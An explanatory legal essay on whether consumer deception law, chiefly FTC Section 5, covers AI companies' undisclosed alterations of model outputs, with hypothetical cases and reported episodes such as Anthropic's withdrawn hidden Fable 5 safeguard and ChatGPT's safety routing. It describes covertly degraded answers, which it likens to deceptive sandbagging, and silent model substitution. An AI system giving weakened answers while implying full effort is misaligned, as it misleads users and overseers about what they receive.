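# Consumer deception law and the undisclosed alteration of AI outputs

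## What undisclosed alteration is and who can carry it out

Undisclosed alteration is a deliberate change to a prompt (the text that reaches the AI model), a model or an answer that a company does not tell the user about in a way the user would notice. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to answer written requests. A user's request passes through the computers of at least one company, often two or three, before the reply comes back. Each company can change the wording of the request, the choice of model, the amount of computing the model gets, or the reply itself. Many of these changes help the user. Others save the company money, serve a safety policy or please an advertiser, and the reply looks much the same either way.

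For most of a century, consumer law has dealt with sellers who hide a product's faults or sell a cheaper product under the same label. In the United States, the central rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The European Union has its own rules on misleading sellers, online platforms, and digital services that don't meet their contracts. Legislators wrote nearly all of these rules with other products in mind. Whether they apply to a company that weakens an AI's answer without telling the user depends on who made the change, what the company had led the user to expect, and what the user lost as a result.

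### The path of a request

The developer is the company that trains a model and runs it or licenses it to others. The operator is the business that builds a product on that model and deals with the user, who types the request and relies on the answer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. OpenAI's documents can be slightly confusing here because they call the businesses that buy access to its models "developers". Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls them operators.

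When a tenant uploads a lease to a contract-review app and asks whether it renews automatically, the app's operator receives the request first, and its software adds text to it. Most of that text is the system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's words. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its account of how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic writes that operators work mainly through the system prompt but can also inject text into the conversation. It tells the model to assume that the user may not be able to see the operator's instructions.

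The operator's software then sends the package over an API, the interface through which one company's program calls another's. Sometimes the package goes through another business on the way. Operators can buy Anthropic's models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or use relays, which claim to pass requests to the model the customer picked. Because the customer gets back only text, Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, devised a statistical test to check whether a relay is using that model.

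The developer may also add text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, reserves the right to insert system messages that steer the model, and warns that businesses using the API may not know those messages exist. An operator can therefore be as unaware of the developer's additions as the user is of the operator's. Filters may then inspect the request, and a router may choose among several models. The chosen model writes an answer, which more filters may inspect before it goes back to the operator. The operator's software can trim, extend or replace the answer before it appears on the tenant's screen.

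Only a company that is both the developer and the operator can follow a request from end to end. When they are separate companies, the operator knows what it sent to the developer and what came back. The developer knows what it received and what it returned, but OpenAI points out that its model cannot determine whether there is a separate user, or how the messages it handles relate to what that user sees.

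### Ways to change an answer

The easiest technique is to add a sentence to the system prompt. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that instructs its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that nobody takes its remarks as advice about delays. That instruction is harmless, and the assistant can tell a customer who asks that the subject is off limits. A company could also use the system prompt to instruct its assistant to speak well of one brand.

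Prompt rewriting changes or adds to the user's request before the model sees it. Image generators do this routinely. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes a language model that automatically revises each prompt to improve the picture. The operator can read the revised prompt in a field of the returned data. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* page describes the same step for DALL-E 3, an image model that its service stopped offering in March 2026. Operators could read the rewritten prompt but could not switch the rewriting off. In Microsoft's example, a six-word request for a watercolor of the Seattle skyline becomes four sentences that add a setting sun and Mount Rainier in the distance.

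An operator can also remove text when it rewrites a prompt. Developers usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, so an operator that cuts half the lease out of each prompt pays less, and the model answers without that half.

Routing sends a request to one of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation. Smaller "mini" versions take over once a user reaches the usage limit. A fallback answers the request with a different, usually weaker, model than the one the user selected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a disclosed fallback. If a filter detects a cybersecurity topic in Anthropic's web, desktop or mobile apps, a model from its Opus line answers instead, and the user gets a notice naming that model. An operator on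 the API gets a refusal with a reason or, if it has opted in to automatic fallback, a record of the switch in the returned data. The operator then decides whether to tell the user about the switch.

A provider can also secretly switch models to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026) analyzes partial substitution, in which a cheaper model answers some requests while the customer pays for the advertised one. No single response is enough to reveal the substitution.

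A company can also keep the same model but have it do less work. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a setting called effort controls how much of this they do. Anthropic describes the setting to operators as a tradeoff between thoroughness and token use. A company can also save by quantizing the model, which means compressing its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need to about a quarter but loses some precision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls serving a 4-bit model where customers expect the 16-bit one a "cheat", and *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) classes the abuse of quantization, along with model substitution and overbilling, as economically motivated deviations. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025)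 traces the motive to the high cost of running large models and the pressure to respond fast, though this does not show how often providers act on it.

Two more techniques work inside the model. As a model runs, it turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to some trait or topic, and the developer adds it to the activations while the model is running. If *h* is the activation at one layer, the model continues from *h* + α*v* instead, where *v* is the vector and α sets its strength. The prompt and the weights stay the same, so an operator that checked both would not find the change. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the developer trains a small add-on for the model and leaves nearly all the original weights unchanged. The developer can then turn on the add-on for chosen requests only.

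Anthropic named both methods, along with prompt modification, when it described the first version of a Fable 5 safeguard against requests about building frontier AI models. It wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Anthropic replaced them with a visible fallback within days.

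The last opportunity to alter an output comes after the model has generated it. Microsoft filters the output of its image service and reports the category when it blocks something. At this stage, a developer or operator could instead use simple text rules or a second model to delete a paragraph, soften a warning or add a recommendation without disclosing the change.

### What does not count

Models make mistakes without anyone's interference, so a wrong answer alone is not evidence of alteration. In the definition, "deliberate" describes the change, and the company need not want the harm. An operator that trims prompts may hope that accuracy holds up, but if it continues after accuracy drops, it has accepted worse answers. That is output degradation, just as making answers worse on purpose is.

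Companies tend to draw the line at intent. Anthropic lowered the default effort in its coding tool from high to medium on March 4, 2026, to shorten long delays, and wrote in a later post about complaints, "We never intentionally degrade our models." That claim can be consistent with the change if "degrade" means wanting worse answers. But under much of consumer law, a seller's good intentions are no defense.

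A visible refusal is different because the user knows to look elsewhere. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, allows the model to decline all or part of a task, and even to keep its reasons to itself, as long as it is open about not helping. It prohibits "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a lower-quality response while implying that it is the best the model can do.

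An announced update also falls outside the definition, even if users dislike it, because users who know that the service has changed can complain, adjust or cancel. Anthropic's apps now list effort levels in a menu that marks the default and warns that higher levels use up the subscriber's allowance faster. Fortune (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 some paying subscribers could not change the lower default effort level. A setting that users can see but not change raises a question about choice, which is separate from concealment.

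It is hard to draw the line between an announcement and a notice that no user will find. OpenAI published a description of the GPT-5 router, yet Fortune (2025) found that many users assumed they were talking to a single model. Anthropic disclosed its hidden Fable 5 safeguard in a 319-page system card. A user who found the passage would have learned that some answers were weaker, but could not have told whether theirs was one of them. A developer may also notify only the operator, its own customer, by returning a rewritten prompt or a record of a fallback, and the person reading the answer may not know about the change.

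### Four test cases

Four cases about one imaginary product, with invented figures, illustrate the legal questions. An operator sells a contract-review assistant for $30 a month to 100,000 subscribers, most of them private individuals checking leases, phone contracts and job offers. That brings in $3 million a month. Each subscriber sends 20 requests a month, 2 million in all, and the assistant answers 90% of them correctly. The operator's website names the developer's model and does not mention any change to prompts or answers.

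| Case | Who acts | What the company does | Requests affected per month | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Operator | Shortens prompts to save money | All 2 million | Correct answers fall from 90% to 82% |
| B | Developer | Silently weakens answers to requests that a safety filter flags | 600 (3 in 10,000) | Worse answers to those requests only |
| C | Developer | Cuts computation for everyone under the same model name | All 2 million | Correct answers fall from 90% to 82% |
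| D | Operator | Rewrites prompts so that answers favor a sponsor | Any that touch on the sponsor's business | Advice tilts toward the sponsor; accuracy on contract terms may stay at 90% |

A drop of eight percentage points in accuracy raises the number of wrong answers from 200,000 to 360,000 a month. An individual subscriber gets three or four wrong answers a month instead of two, and would have to know which ones were wrong to notice any difference. Cases A and C do identical damage, so any difference in how the law treats them has to come from who made the alteration and who knew about it. The operator knows in Case A, but in Case C it may not know and so continue to advertise the model in good faith.

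Case B affects the same share of traffic as Anthropic's withdrawn safeguard, and its motive is safety. Even if all 600 answers came out wrong, overall accuracy would drop only from 90% to about 89.97%. But the loss falls entirely on a few people, some of whom the filter will have flagged by mistake. A freelance engineer could get a poor reading of a contract's liability clause just because the contract also describes chip designs.

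Case D need not make the assistant any less accurate about what a contract says. The operator could, for example, add a line to each prompt asking the model to present the sponsor's legal insurance as the sensible next step. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats a promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages businesses that use its API to follow the same principles but does not require them to, beyond complying with its usage policies. The promise might therefore not cover an operator like the one in Case D.

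Several kinds of law might apply, and different parties can enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission enforces Section 5, and subscribers cannot sue under it. State attorneys general enforce state consumer protection statutes, and consumers can often sue under them as well. In the US, the FTC and some states enforce rules against dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make. In the EU, dark patterns fall partly under the Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission supervises the largest platforms and national regulators supervise most of the rest. National authorities also enforce EU consumer law, consumers can bring claims under it themselves, and approved consumer organizations can sue on behalf of many consumers at once. Under product liability law, a person injured by a defective product can sue for damages.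 The operator in Case C is itself a customer who got less than it paid for, but as a business it would have to rely mainly on its contract with the developer.

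## Documented cases of hidden changes to AI services

The four test cases have real counterparts. In each episode below, the company confirmed at least part of what it had changed. In most of them, though not the one involving Claude Fable 5, users suspected other changes that the company did not confirm.

| Episode | What the company confirmed | What it told users | Closest test case |
|---|---|---|---|
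| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic weakened answers about building frontier AI models | A passage in a 319-page document, nothing in the conversation | B |
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | OpenAI moved sensitive messages to a different model from the one selected | A blog post weeks earlier, and the model's name if the user asked | B |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Anthropic lowered the default effort, discarded old reasoning and told the model to write less | A message in the product about the first change, an account of all three on April 23 | C for the first change, A for the others |
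| Image generators, 2022 to 2024 | OpenAI rewrote prompts, and Google tuned its model to show a wider range of people | OpenAI published the practice; Google explained after a scandal | D, without the sponsor |

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, which at the time was available only to vetted partners, but it has more safeguards. Most of these are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, quotes Anthropic's launch post about them in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The visible fallback to the older Claude Opus 4.8 covered requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a new model on another model's answers). In Anthropic's early data, these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

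On page 13 of the system card, Anthropic described a different approach for a fourth subject, "frontier LLM development", meaning the work of building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that feed a new model its first huge body of text), the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests under its own name, but less well. Anthropic listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as its methods, but did not specify which it would use for which requests or how much worse the answers would be.

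In the card, Anthropic said it limited the answers because it worried that Claude could speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". These reasons support limiting the answers but don't explain why Anthropic hid the limits. Anthropic also considered help with hacking and biological weapons dangerous, and it made those safeguards visible.

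Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations" (quoted by Willison). If those organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. They were probably heavy users, and if they sent ten times the average, the share would be about 3%. Either way, a few customers would have borne nearly all of the loss, as in Case B. Anthropic did not say how many people would be affected.

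Outsiders could estimate how much the visible safeguards lowered performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Anthropic reported 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own. The passage on the hidden safeguard included no comparable figures. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that the secrecy would prevent academic researchers from benchmarking the model at all. A researcher whose test questions touched on AI development could have measured the weakened model and published the result as Fable 5's.

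The only published details about the safeguard's side effects are in the card's section on model welfare, where Anthropic looks for signs of distress in its models. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic called apparent distress. The launched version did not increase distress compared with the model without the safeguard, but Anthropic did not report whether the reasoning failures had also disappeared. Changing a prompt to make answers vaguer weakens a model in a fairly predictable way. The prototypes suggest that interfering with the model while it runs can go wrong in less predictable ways, and users would not have been warned of that either.

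### The backlash and the reversal

Criticism began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected much of it in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly.

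Some critics objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to run the visible filters, even oversensitive ones, but he objected that the company was "misleading their users" and asked why it had not simply used another classifier. Ball, as quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, likewise objected to degrading the model's help with machine-learning research "without telling the user". Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. A notice would satisfy Lambert's main complaint but not Howard's. Consumer deception law mostly covers complaints like Lambert's, while Howard's is closer to competition policy.

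Anthropic walked back the policy late on Wednesday, June 10, the day after the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes two statements from the company. Anthropic told Wired that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. On its account for software developers, it added that flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 and promised users, "You will see this every time it happens."

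Anthropic also explained the secrecy in its second statement. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it wrote, and making them robust takes time. Someone who can see when a filter is triggered can reword the request until it passes. A visible filter therefore has to cover a wide area around the forbidden subject, so it also catches more innocent requests. A hidden filter gives no such feedback, and Anthropic said such a filter could therefore be narrower, launch sooner and produce "very few false positives".

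On this account, Anthropic deliberately gave users no notice. The safeguard depended on users not knowing when it was active, and the company chose it partly for that reason. Whether safety can justify such a choice is a question about who owes the user an explanation.

Some evidence supports the tradeoff Anthropic described. Its spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers, and the visible filters were already making mistakes. The day after the release, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. The same question got a normal answer a day later.

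But that episode also counts against hidden filters. The reporter noticed the error because Anthropic displayed it. Users could see the biology blocks and complain about them, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut those blocks by about 85% in August 2026. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. A hidden filter that made the same mistakes would have drawn few such complaints, because users would have blamed the model or their own prompts. Nor could outsiders have tested the claim of "very few false positives" if the filter had been hidden.

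Anthropic rewrote the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in a changelog at the front. Section 1.5 now describes a visible fallback. It no longer gives the 0.03% estimate, only the assurance that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". The original wording survives in quotations by Willison, Lambert and others. One of these sources, thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the hidden version "a serious mistake" that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours. Anyone bringing a claim over those days would have to rely on these quotations or on an archived edition of the card.

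The visible approach continued in at least the next version of the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, describes classifiers that either switch to a less capable model or end the conversation with a block. Anthropic tested blocked AI research requests with a fallback to Opus 5. It also found that falling back, even visibly, made the system's behavior slightly worse on several safety measures, because the substitute model was less well aligned.

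Anthropic had published the policy for Fable 5, which helps its position, whereas the hypothetical developer in Case B publishes nothing. In both cases, an operator building on the model would have received an unmarked, weakened answer and passed it on to its users.

The evidence is also unusual because almost all of it comes from the company. The critics were reacting to Anthropic's own description of the policy on page 13, and none of those quoted above pointed to a particular answer that the safeguard had spoiled.

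### ChatGPT's safety routing

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced on its blog that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. The routing would apply regardless of which model the user had first selected. A week before the announcement, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company.

In late September, subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some replies sounded different. Many of them valued this older model for its warmth. OpenAI had withdrawn it in August when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after protests. These subscribers therefore had good reason to think they were paying partly for the choice of model, and some accused OpenAI of secretly replacing GPT-4o with another one.

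Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a reply on X that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system that could switch models mid-chat when sensitive or emotional topics came up. He wrote that the system judged each message separately, so any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Users who trust the model menu have no reason to ask, so this mainly helps those who already suspect a switch.

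Some subscribers examined the data that ChatGPT sent to their browsers and reported finding a separate safety model. Others posted examples of mild personal remarks that they believed had triggered the switch. In reply, Turley confirmed the routing but did not say how sensitive the filter was or how many users it affected.

In an October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and that a similar share showed signs of heavy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. With more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is over 1.2 million people. These are estimates of distress, not counts of rerouted messages. If the filter also caught ordinary emotional conversation, as subscribers claimed, it would have affected more people.

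This episode also resembles Case B, since a safety filter determined whose answers would change. But OpenAI said the substitute model would handle these conversations better, and for someone in a crisis that may well have been true. Any loss to subscribers is therefore hard to express as a drop in accuracy. They had selected one product and received another, and if they knew this could happen, they had learned it from a blog post. A court would have to decide whether that is a loss when the replacement may be as good or better.

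Routing had already caused confusion a month earlier, when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. The router that chose between its fast and slow models broke for part of a day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The breakdown was not deliberate, so it falls outside the definition of undisclosed alteration, but users could not tell a broken router from one working as OpenAI intended.

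### The decline of Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits a customer's software on request. In early 2026, its users complained for weeks that it had become careless and forgetful. Goldman wrote that Anthropic had been "quietly rolling out changes" that developers said had degraded the tool. Anthropic published its own account on April 23 and traced the complaints to three separate changes.

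The first was the March 4 cut in default effort. Long waits had sometimes made the program seem frozen, and Anthropic's internal tests had found that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence but greatly shortened waits. Anthropic said a message in the product had explained the new default, which fits poorly with the word "quietly". Most users stayed on the default, though, and the complaints continued. Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7 and called the cut the wrong tradeoff, the same phrase it used about Fable 5 two months later.

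The second change, on March 26, was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once if a Claude Code session had been idle for more than an hour, so that the session would resume faster. Because of a bug, Claude Code went on deleting reasoning at every later step. The model kept working but no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The third was a line that Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16 to make the model less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, it hurt the quality of the model's code. Anthropic did not detect this in its first tests, but a broader set later showed a drop of about 3% on one evaluation. The company removed the line on April 20. When it published its account three days later, it also reset all subscribers' usage limits, which was some compensation in kind.

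Many users had suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had secretly compressed the model or swapped in a weaker one. Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, analyzed thousands of her team's session logs and found that the model had begun to read much less code before editing it. This was good evidence that the tool's behavior had changed, but the logs could not establish the cause. Anthropic denied any intentional degradation and reported that the changes had not affected its API, which would rule out a weaker model. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account, because the tests that might detect a substitution use only the model's answers and need many of them.

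In September 2025, after weeks of complaints about Claude's answers, Anthropic blamed three infrastructure bugs, one of which had sent some requests to servers configured for a different kind of job. In the worst hour, that bug affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic wrote that it never reduced quality because of demand or server load. If so, the decline users noticed was real, but they were wrong to suspect that it was deliberate.

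Of the three changes in spring 2026, the lower effort setting is close to Case C, in which a developer cuts computation for everyone under the same model name. It is milder because Anthropic announced the new default and offered a menu for changing it. The deleted reasoning and the instruction to write less are closer to Case A, since both changed the text that the model worked from. Anthropic meant to delete the reasoning once, but accidentally deleted it repeatedly. Case C also involves an uninformed business between the developer and the user, whereas Anthropic was both developer and operator in all three changes. Anthropic did not publish the number of affected users, but a default reaches everyone who does not override it.

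### Rewritten image prompts

In July 2022 OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would produce more diverse people when a prompt did not specify race or gender, but it did not explain how. Users tested the system with unfinished prompts such as "a person holding a sign that says". Some of the signs came back with words such as "black" or "female", which suggested that OpenAI was adding those words to the end of the prompt. OpenAI disclosed more about DALL-E 3 in 2023. It documented that ChatGPT rewrote each request, partly to specify the attributes of people, and ChatGPT users could open an image and read the prompt used to generate it.

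In February 2024, Google's Gemini assistant drew racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and American founding fathers, and Google stopped it from making pictures of people. Users who questioned the assistant reported that it was adding ethnic terms to their prompts, though a model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence. Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, but he did not mention rewritten prompts.

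These are the closest real counterparts to Case D, because the companies steered the content of the output toward an aim the user had not chosen. But nobody paid them to do it, and the aim was fairer representation. A person who asked for a historical scene could also see at once that the picture was wrong, whereas a subscriber in Case D cannot tell from a recommendation for the sponsor's insurance that the advice was biased.

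## Deception under the FTC Act: statements, omissions and what matters to consumers

Section 5 bans deceptive practices without defining them, and for decades the FTC worked out the meaning case by case. The FTC (1983) summarized the results in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter sent to a congressional committee over the dissents of two commissioners. Under the statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a representation, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product. The FTC doesn't have to show that the practice actually fooled a customer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in a comment to the agency.

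The test for deception deliberately leaves out any weighing of harm against benefits. In *International Harvester*, a decision about dangerous tractors, the FTC (1984) reasoned that deception never brings offsetting benefits. An AI company that hides a change can usually point to benefits, such as shorter waits, lower costs or fewer dangerous answers, but these no longer count once the FTC shows that the change was deceptive. Most of the legal argument is therefore about whether a hidden change fits the definition of deception.

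### Model names, usage limits and slogans

A model's name in a menu is an express claim, meaning one that states a fact outright. If a subscriber selects GPT-4o and a different model answers while the menu still shows GPT-4o, the claim is false. Secretly substituting one model for another is the easiest kind of alteration to fit into the FTC's deception test.

Claims about quantity are harder to judge. Suppose a company sells a plan with "5x usage" and counts usage in messages. If it later halves the computation behind each message, subscribers still get five times as many messages as the basic plan used to provide, but only two and a half times the computing. The claim is true if "usage" means messages but false if it means computing. Under the 1983 statement, the seller is liable for the false reading if reasonable consumers would understand the claim that way. An "unlimited" plan that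 moves heavy users to a smaller model raises the same problem, because subscribers may reasonably expect unlimited use of the advertised model.

Anthropic made an express claim about performance when it launched Claude Fable 5. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, the company wrote that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5. But the hidden safeguard against AI research worked without a fallback, so a session it weakened would have counted among the 95%, and the claim was wrong for that session. Anthropic could answer that the safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic and that "effectively" allows for exceptions.

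Few companies expressly promise to run a model at full strength every time, so the FTC would have to show that they imply it. The leading case on implied claims is *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Flaum, 1992), which concerned ads for cheese slices. Kraft advertised that it made each slice from five ounces of milk, and the same ads praised the slices' calcium. The milk claim was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium, and the FTC found that the ads implied a slice had all of it. Kraft argued that the agency could not find an implied claim without consumer evidence such as a survey. A federal appeals court rejected the argument, holding that the FTC may rely on its own reading if the claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". The FTC needs outside evidence for claims that are barely discernible, and Judge Flaum thought there was a good policy argument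 for using such evidence more often.

The FTC has sometimes lost for lack of evidence of what consumers assumed. In the 1970s it dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked crafts in Alaska because the agency's lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. A model name could raise the same difficulty. The name "Claude Fable 5" clearly implies that Fable 5 will answer, but it is much less clear that it implies a certain number of bits per weight or amount of reasoning, which most subscribers have never thought about. A survey could ask whether people expect the same name to mean the same quality from one month to the next, without mentioning either technical detail. The FTC would be wise to have the results before it brought a case on the name alone.

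In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) presses this point against the agency's 2026 proposal on hidden steering. The FTC had cited a finding that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that the finding shows that users rely on AI, not what they believe about how companies design it. People might rely on an assistant while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. He is right that the finding doesn't show what users believe, but reliance on that scale suggests that a hidden drop in quality would matter to them.

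The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Sayyed considers slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" to be puffery. But the FTC once refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery when a company used it to sell a television antenna, because the phrase lent weight to the company's other exaggerated claims. A sentence like Anthropic's "We never intentionally degrade our models" is a factual claim about the company's conduct, not puffery, and internal records could prove it false.

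### When silence misleads

Some International Harvester tractors could spray hot gasoline over a farmer who loosened the fuel cap while the engine was hot or running. For years, the company did not warn its customers effectively, and the FTC had to decide when saying too little amounts to deception.

A half-truth can be deceptive. The makers of Geritol, a tonic containing iron and vitamins, advertised that it relieved tiredness without adding that it could not treat the causes of most tiredness. Silence can also be deceptive if the circumstances imply something false. The FTC gave the example of a new economy car with a top speed of 35 miles per hour. Buyers assume that any car can reach 55, so the seller would have to disclose the lower limit. In earlier cases, the agency had acted against companies that sold used products as new, and against companies that sold abridged books without saying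 that they were abridged.

A pure omission occurs when a seller says nothing on a subject and nothing in the circumstances gives that silence a meaning. The FTC does not treat pure omissions as deceptive, even when the seller could have corrected a buyer's false belief. Buyers may be wrong about anything, including the sodium in canned beans or the canner's policy on trade with Chile, and an advertisement that corrected every possible mistake would be filled with disclaimers. The FTC also observed that a pure omission usually isn't deliberate.

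Showing a model's name while serving a weakened version could be treated as a statement or as an omission. The closest comparison is an abridged book sold under its original title. The title is accurate, but the reader gets less than it led them to expect. Likewise, a developer that quantizes a model or cuts its reasoning keeps the name but removes part of what customers thought it stood for. The comparison is imperfect because an abridgment can be checked against the complete text, whereas a hosted model has no official full-strength version and developers adjust their models all the time. Published test scores can serve as the standard instead. If a developer advertises a model with a score of 88% on a coding test and then serves a configuration that scores 80%, customers can hold it to the advertised score.

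The FTC's reasons for excusing pure omissions also apply poorly to deliberate alteration. A company that weakens a model on purpose doesn't have to guess which of many facts its customers might have wrong, because it made the change itself. Still, the FTC defined a pure omission by the circumstances of the silence, and a company's knowledge alone does not make its silence a claim. A small optimization that no user would notice or care about would probably count as a pure omission, even if the company made it deliberately and told nobody.

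Anthropic may have told a half-truth about Fable 5. In its launch post, the company promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn". Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic described the hidden safeguard in the system card. If the post left that safeguard out, readers had good reason to think an incomplete list was complete. Anthropic's best reply is that the post also referred readers to the system card for its wider set of safeguards.

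Sellers also imply that a product is reasonably fit for its purpose simply by offering it for sale. The FTC charged International Harvester with deception on this theory, but the charge failed. The company had made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors, and the FTC knew of twelve injuries in more than 40 years from fuel spraying out of them, a rate below 0.001%. Because the defect so rarely caused injury, the tractors were still fit for normal use. The commissioners instead held the company liable for unfairness, which required them to weigh costs and benefits.

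### Which consumers, and what matters to them

A reasonable consumer need not be careful or expert. The FTC protects a significant minority of reasonable people as well as the majority, but not the few who hold unreasonable beliefs, such as that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. It asks only whether consumers understood a claim reasonably, not whether they were wise to believe it. In *International Harvester*, the agency explained that a seller who advertises a cure for baldness cannot argue that buyers were foolish to believe the advertisement. An AI company that names one model and serves another therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that everyone knows these services change behind the scenes.

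When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges it as an ordinary member of that group would understand it. For example, it reads drug advertisements to doctors in light of what doctors know. The FTC protected the tractor buyers as consumers even though they were farmers buying equipment for their businesses, so programmers and small firms that pay for AI tools can count as consumers too. A programmer is more likely than most buyers to know that providers compress models and to read the documentation, but is also more likely to take an exact model identifier as a precise specification.

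Materiality is often the easiest element to prove because the FTC can presume it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with implied claims that the seller meant to make. It also presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the missing information to evaluate the product. It usually treats information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, safety, effectiveness or cost, as material too. Accuracy is surely a central characteristic of a contract-review assistant. For other implied claims, the FTC promised to take "special caution", and Sayyed argues that the FTC should prove materiality in each case, especially where a distortion affects only some answers.

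The FTC may infer that a feature matters to consumers if a product that has it costs more than a comparable one without it. Kraft's sales rose during its campaign even though its slices cost about 40% more than imitation cheese. Similarly, when companies charge extra for a better model, that is evidence that customers care which model they get. Kraft countered with a survey in which only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying the slices if they knew about the lost calcium. Judge Flaum upheld the finding of materiality anyway, because other surveys showed that calcium mattered to buyers and the ads had substantially overstated how much the slices contained.

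A difference can also matter without making the product worse. The FTC does not ask whether consumers have good reasons for their preferences, so subscribers who chose GPT-4o for its warmth could complain about a substitute even if it handled sensitive conversations better. But a measurable difference between two versions of a model is immaterial if it would not change anyone's choices.

Information can be material if it affects what consumers do after they buy a product. In a complaint against Volkswagen, the FTC objected to inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which owners needed only after they had the car. Similarly, a user who knew that an answer was weaker might ask again, try another assistant or pay a lawyer to read the lease. Anthropic's explanation for hiding its safeguard, that people could probe a visible one, is awkward because it means the company withheld the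 information because users would have acted on it. Anthropic was thinking of people who wanted to evade the rules, but a researcher flagged by mistake would also have acted differently, by going to a competitor.

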